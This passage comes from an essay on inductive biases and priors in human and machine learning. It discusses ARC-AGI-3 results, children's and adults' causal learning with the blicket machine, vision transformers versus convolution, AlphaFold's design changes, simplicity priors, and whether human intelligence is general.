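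The private games are new, so the models can't have memorised the solutions, but nobody knows how much of their training was relevant to the games. Chollet's control over experience is therefore still missing, even if only relevant information should count, as a defender of the models could argue. Most of what a language model reads may have nothing to do with moving coloured blocks around a grid, but the internet contains the source code of many games and long discussions of how to play others. Companies can also generate practice games that resemble the test, as the foundation suspects they did with the grid puzzles.

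The test doesn't control for people's experience either. The foundation describes its games as a test of "innate reasoning rather than acquired knowledge", but the people who played them were adults who had spent decades among objects that fall and bounce. They probably knew something about video games too, and the games use conventions that people have to learn, such as levels of increasing difficulty and, in at least one game, three lives. As with the altered platform game, adults' success can't show which of their priors are inborn.

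Even with these gaps, the scores of 2026 count against Marcus's list of things to build in. In March, results were below 1%, which a sceptic could have taken as evidence that networks lack something people start with. By September, a network that had begun with random connections was playing unfamiliar games involving objects, physics and goals in fewer actions than most people. Designers therefore don't need to write in representations of objects and agents for a machine to learn such games quickly. This is compatible with the position of Lake and colleagues, who allowed that fast learners might acquire such priors from experience. It also fits the view that priors come from an outer loop of slow learning, since ARC-AGI-3 measures only the fast learning that follows.

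### Easy questions about pictures

A language model playing ARC-AGI-3 receives each frame as text, with a symbol for every square. Unlike an infant, it doesn't have to find an object's edges in a blurry scene or recognise the object from a new angle. On tests that use ordinary pictures, models have had more trouble with tasks that people find easy.

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models* (2025), Li, Gao and colleagues tested more than 200 models that accept both images and text. The questions covered twelve abilities that children acquire at different ages, from object permanence to understanding tools and other people's intentions. Children master the simpler abilities first, but the models did worse on those than on the more advanced ones. Larger models were better at the advanced abilities but improved much less, or not at all, on the simple ones.

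The researchers also altered some pictures to reverse the correct answer while keeping most of the scene the same. Many models got one version right and the other wrong, which suggests that they were relying on what usually goes with such a scene. The altered Atari games exposed the same weakness. However, all of these models are older than any in the table of ARC-AGI-3 scores.

Newer models do much better on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Kelly and colleagues in November 2026, contains 544 questions that are simple for people. The exam was built from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so it targets the models' known weak points. The five best of the 18 models tested still answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The exam covers more than core knowledge, so it doesn't directly show whether the deficits Li's group found have gone.

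Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with mistakes about text. It is therefore risky to treat a model's failure on a picture as a gap in its core knowledge. A model may encode the fact that a solid ball can't pass through a wall and still misjudge where the wall is. Developmental psychologists face the same problem when they interpret why toddlers search in the wrong place for a fallen toy.

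The models also performed unevenly on the exam. When Kelly and colleagues required a model to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly different versions of a question, the average for the best five fell to 86%. Spelke describes core systems as working automatically, so one might expect them to be more reliable than that. But looking-time experiments can't measure infants' consistency in the same way, because each infant sees only a few events and researchers compare group averages.

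## Which priors matter and what they cost in generality

A prior speeds up learning where it matches the world and slows it down where it doesn't. Dubey and colleagues illustrated the drawback with a small game that contained a robot, a princess and some hidden rewards. Thirty people assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found the hidden rewards and scored almost four times as much.

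The designers deliberately made the players' assumption wrong in this game, though it would have been right in most games. The players also had no way to notice their mistake. A prior about where to look affects what evidence a learner gets, so people who act on it may never see the evidence against it. *Development of Elective Flexibility and Related Cognitive Functions Across Three Cultures* describes a similar experiment by Liquin and Gopnik, in which the obvious answer led to a wrong conclusion. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and learned the true structure better, although the wider evidence on how this kind of flexibility develops is mixed.

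### Children, adults and unusual causes

Children can also be better than adults at learning from evidence someone else shows them. *When children are better (or at least more open-minded) learners than adults* (Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, 2014) tested this with the block machine mentioned earlier, which lit up and played music when the right blocks, called "blickets", were on top. In one condition, four- and five-year-olds and university students watched blocks that did nothing alone but started the machine as a pair.

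The experimenter then brought out new blocks. Block D failed to start the machine three times by itself and block E failed once, but the machine started whenever D and F were on it together. F may have started the machine on its own, or the machine may have needed two blickets. Only someone who had learned from the earlier blocks that the machine needs a combination had much reason to call D a blicket. In the second experiment, 92% of the children called D a blicket, compared with 25% of the adults.

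Adults might just apply the word "blicket" more strictly, so the researchers also asked people which blocks they would use to start the machine. Of 25 children, 21 chose more than one block, while 18 of 28 adults chose just one. None of the children who had seen single blocks work chose more than one, so the others weren't just piling on blocks. Children also learned from the evidence, since only 42% of those who had seen no earlier blocks called D a blicket.

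Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, repeated the test at the ages in between. The share who called D a blicket was 56% at ages 6 to 7, 60% at 9 to 11 and 28% at 12 to 14. Each condition had about 30 children per age group, so the overall decline is clearer than the exact pattern across ages.

The finding has held up in Peru, in a study by some of the same researchers. Wente, Kimura and colleagues (2019) found in *Causal Learning Across Culture and Socioeconomic Status* that 87% of the children and 10% of the adults called D a blicket after seeing that the machine needed a combination. But the Peruvian adults called the earlier pair blickets only about a quarter of the time, even though those two blocks had plainly started the machine together. Many may have been unwilling to call a block a blicket if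 it couldn't work alone. The question about which blocks to choose could have settled this, but it didn't translate well into Spanish, so the researchers left those answers out of their analysis.

They also tested low-income children in the United States, who had trouble even when single blocks worked. These children called a block that did nothing a blicket about half the time, while better-off children did so about 15% of the time. The low-income children's results are therefore a weak test of whether children learn unusual rules easily.

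Adults do better when they can choose their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 306 adults a similar machine with four objects. Some chose which objects to test, and others watched tests someone else had chosen. When the machine needed two objects together, 69% of those who chose their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who only watched. Both groups saw the same evidence, so choosing the tests must have helped.

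A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% found the right objects. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the outcomes of the tests they choose. That is plausible, but the group may also have been confused by seeing results that didn't match the tests they had just proposed. Either way, adults can overcome their preference for single causes when they get enough of the right evidence.

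Language models can have the same preference. According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), GX-Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that models reliably learned single-cause rules on this task but failed on combinations. A prior learned from human writing may well include human blind spots. The preference needn't be permanent, though, since GPT-5 solved 22 of 24 combination problems in the experiment by Samiei's group.

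### What a bias is worth as data grow

Engineers can measure the value of a bias more directly than psychologists can, by training networks with and without it on the same data. Convolution is the best-studied case. Its main rival is the vision transformer, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2020 in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and learns from the data which patches to compare. It has very little built-in information about which patches are neighbours.

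The transformers did worse than convolutional networks of similar size when trained on 1.3 million images. With 14 million images the two performed about equally, and with 300 million the transformers did better. In tests on smaller samples of the largest collection, the transformers overtook the convolutional networks somewhere between 9 million and 90 million images.

That range varies with the models compared and how they are trained. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, compared a transformer with GoogLeNet, a small convolutional network from 2014. GoogLeNet did better on CIFAR, which has 50,000 training images, but the transformer was already ahead on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million. Hugo Touvron and colleagues made transformers competitive on ImageNet alone by training them on distorted copies of the images and on a convolutional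 network's answers. That method puts much of the missing bias into the training data. The chick experiments also showed that transformers can learn to recognise an object from what a single newborn chick sees.

It is also unclear whether convolution ever becomes a handicap. In 2023 Samuel Smith and colleagues at DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion images and matched the published results of transformers that had used similar amounts of computation. Convolution therefore helps a great deal with a million images and perhaps not at all with several hundred million, but that doesn't mean it makes the network worse.

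AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a better example of a bias that reduced generality. It represented each amino acid, the building block of a protein, as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and its design guaranteed that turning the whole molecule wouldn't change the predicted shape. These assumptions suited proteins, but a program built around amino acids has no natural way to handle DNA or a drug.

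AlphaFold 3, which Josh Abramson and colleagues described in 2024, covers all of these. It predicts each atom's position directly, starting from random positions and gradually removing the noise. The designers dropped the rigid pieces, the guaranteed symmetry and the training penalties for chemically impossible structures. They also greatly reduced the part of the network that compares a protein with its evolutionary relatives. They randomly rotated the training examples to teach the program that orientation doesn't matter.

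The new program was more accurate as well as broader, but it made some mistakes that the old assumptions had helped to prevent. On one test, 4.4% of its predictions contained a part that was the mirror image of the correct one, and atoms sometimes overlapped. It also tended to predict orderly structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. The designers reduced this problem by adding predictions from a version of AlphaFold 2 to the training data, so the new program learned from examples to imitate its predecessor on these regions.

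AlphaFold 3 changed too many things at once to show how much symmetry alone helps. Johann Brehmer and colleagues tested symmetry separately in *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (2024), using networks that predict how solid objects move and collide. Networks with built-in symmetry learned from less data. Ordinary networks closed this gap when they trained long enough on rotated copies of the data, but the networks with built-in symmetry did better at every compute budget tested. This counts against a strict reading of Sutton's bitter lesson, at least for a symmetry that holds exactly, because building in the symmetry may save computation even when a learner has enough data to do without it.

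### Hard and soft biases

How much generality a learner loses to a bias depends largely on whether evidence can override the bias. A hard bias excludes some hypotheses altogether, as it did for the learner that could consider only six rules. The Bayesian learner, which kept 10% of its belief for the other 250, had a soft bias, which only makes some hypotheses less probable.

In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that hard biases are unnecessary and usually undesirable. His simplest example is fitting a curve to points. A quadratic can bend only once, so it can't follow a complicated pattern, while a curve with fifteen adjustable powers of x can bend enough to fit the noise in a small sample. Wilson keeps all fifteen powers but penalises the higher ones more, so the curve bends only as much as the data require. In his tests on three problems, this did at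 least as well as either alternative at every sample size.

The mathematics resembles the earlier bound on the number of examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √[(ln (1/P(h)) + ln (1/δ)) / 2n]

Here P(h) is the prior probability of the rule the learner settles on, and n is the number of examples. The formula doesn't include the size of the hypothesis space, so a learner can consider an enormous number of rules and still generalise well, provided the one it settles on had a reasonable prior probability.

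With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a rule with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, has an error on new cases that exceeds its training error by at most 2.2 percentage points. For a rule with a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is about 19 points, and the learner would need about 700,000 examples to bring it down to 2.2. A learner can therefore still learn an unlikely rule if it has enough examples, unless the rule's prior probability is zero.

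Soft biases can work well too. Wilson describes networks whose design encourages symmetry without requiring it. They often did as well as networks with built-in symmetry on molecules, where the symmetry is exact, and much better where the symmetry was only approximate. He also cites evidence that trained vision transformers can respond more consistently than convolutional networks when a picture shifts sideways, because small technical flaws keep convolution from being perfectly consistent.

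His case is strongest for learners that have plenty of data and enough computation. Brehmer's results suggest that a hard symmetry can still be worth having when computation is limited. The distinction between hard and soft biases is also less clear in living animals. The chicks that kept searching in the natural place after thousands of contrary events may have had a soft bias in principle, but over four days it had the same effect as a hard one.

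### Simplicity as a bias for everything

If soft biases give up little generality, perhaps a single one could serve for every subject. The leading candidate is a preference for simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces the data. A very short program can print "01" a million times, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the list of results can reproduce a million coin tosses.

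Almost all possible data are like the coin tosses. At most about one random string in 500,000 has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself, because there are too few short programs. Real-world data tend to be more compressible. Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels in many collections of pictures and tables, and the labels in most of them shrank well below the size that random labels would need.

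Networks also favour simplicity, even outside the subjects their designers had in mind. The researchers turned tables on subjects such as airline delays into small pictures, with one pixel for each column, and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted new cases well, even though neighbouring pixels were unrelated. Untrained language models with random connections also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complicated ones, and training strengthened this tendency.

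None of this contradicts the no-free-lunch theorem, since nearly all the rules it averages over are as patternless as coin tosses. A preference for simplicity helps in a world full of patterns, but it would fail if simple patterns reliably broke down. Goldblum and colleagues rightly conclude that the theorem gives engineers no reason to design a special learner for each subject. Hume's problem remains, however, because the only evidence that the world will stay compressible is that it has been so far.

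A preference for simplicity does less to explain how quickly people learn. By one calculation, a program could choose among 100 million models by testing each on 20,000 examples held back from training, with little risk of picking one that did well only by luck. That helps an engineer who has that much data, but it doesn't explain how a child could learn what a dog is from seeing three.

But a rule's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. In the invented grid puzzle, "keep the biggest object" is a short rule for a learner that already has the concept of an object. A learner that has only coloured squares must first define an object. If the rule takes 10 bits in one language and 1,000 in the other, the bound implies that the second learner needs about 70 times as many examples for the same guarantee. However, it has to learn the definition only once and can then use it in every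 later puzzle.

A preference for simplicity can't replace priors about objects or agents when a learner has little experience, though it may help the learner acquire them over many tasks. Much of the disagreement between nativists and empiricists could be stated as the question of which concepts a child's first language of thought contains and which the child has to define.

### Whether human intelligence is general

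If people learn quickly because their priors fit a particular world, human intelligence may be less general than it seems. François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*, that general intelligence does not exist and that human intelligence is specialised for the problems of being human.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* notes that people are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a page. When asked for the longest route, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The two problems are equally easy to state, but animals that walk have only needed to find short routes.

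Yann LeCun took the same side in December 2025, saying in an interview that the idea of general intelligence makes no sense because people are highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some extent, but he argued that a brain, like a large AI model, can in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He also thought it remarkable that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess and airliners.

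LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and that what a brain can do efficiently matters more than what it could do with unlimited resources. To support this, he counted the possible rules for turning signals from the optic nerve into a yes-or-no answer. The nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such rules, just as three inputs allow 2^(2^3) = 256. A brain with 10^14 connections, each described by 32 bits, can be in at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) states. The first exponent has about 300,000 digits and the second has 16, so a brain can represent only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

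The arithmetic is correct, but by that measure every possible machine would be absurdly specialised. Nearly all the rules counted are patternless tables that nobody will ever need. It is more useful to ask how many problems people can learn among those that have some pattern. Chollet's routes are better evidence on that, since the problem people solve badly is as simple as the one they solve well.

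Hassabis's defence has the opposite weakness, because a learner that could master anything given unlimited data might still take thousands of years to learn most of it. People seem to be general in what they can eventually work out, especially with the help of writing and computers, but specialised in what they learn quickly, a view that LeCun and Hassabis could both accept.

Chen draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who found that people arguing over the meaning of "probability" had two separate concepts in mind: how strongly evidence supports a claim, and how often something happens in the long run. The meanings of "general" seem to need separating in the same way.

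### Where each prior would mislead

The main candidates for human priors rest on different kinds of evidence, and each fails in a different sort of environment.

| Prior | Main evidence | Where it would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Objects last and move as one piece | Chicks raised under controlled conditions, infants' looking times | Liquids, which merge and split, and computer files, which people can copy |
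| Things that look alike behave alike | Infants' grouping of objects, adults in altered games | Mimicry, such as a harmless snake that looks venomous |
| Effects have single causes | Children and adults with the block machine | Drugs that are safe alone and dangerous together |
| Agents pursue goals | Looking times at three months, adults learning games | Weather and markets, which have no goals of their own |
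| Sets have a rough number | Newborns matching shapes to syllables, brain recordings at three months | Raindrops that run together, and tasks that need an exact count |
| Simple rules are more probable | Mathematics, compressible data, untrained networks | Encrypted messages, and small samples with accidental patterns |

Expectations about objects have the strongest evidence for being inborn, because they are the only ones experimenters have tested by raising animals in a world that violated them. Studies of similarity show that people rely on it but don't establish whether they were born doing so or learned to. The preference for single causes looks at least partly learned. It grows stronger with age, and years of using light switches and doorbells give people good reason to hold it.

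The prior about agents can also lead people to misjudge one another. In a second experiment, Gopnik and colleagues told people about two dolls that played, or refused to play, on two risky toys. In one version, the pattern showed that the toy, not the doll's character, made the difference. Adults still tended to explain the behaviour by character, saying in effect that a doll was brave or timid. This habit is stronger among Americans and Europeans than among people in China, Japan and Korea, so culture must contribute.

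When there was no evidence either way, twelve- to fourteen-year-olds relied on character about as heavily as adults did. But when the evidence pointed to the toy, they changed their minds more readily than adults or six-year-olds, even though children their age had been as stubborn as adults about the block machine. If young people were flexible only because they had less experience, adolescents should have been about equally flexible in both experiments. Gopnik and colleagues suggest that adolescents are especially ready to learn about other people, which would mean that a learner can hold a strong prior and still give it up easily.
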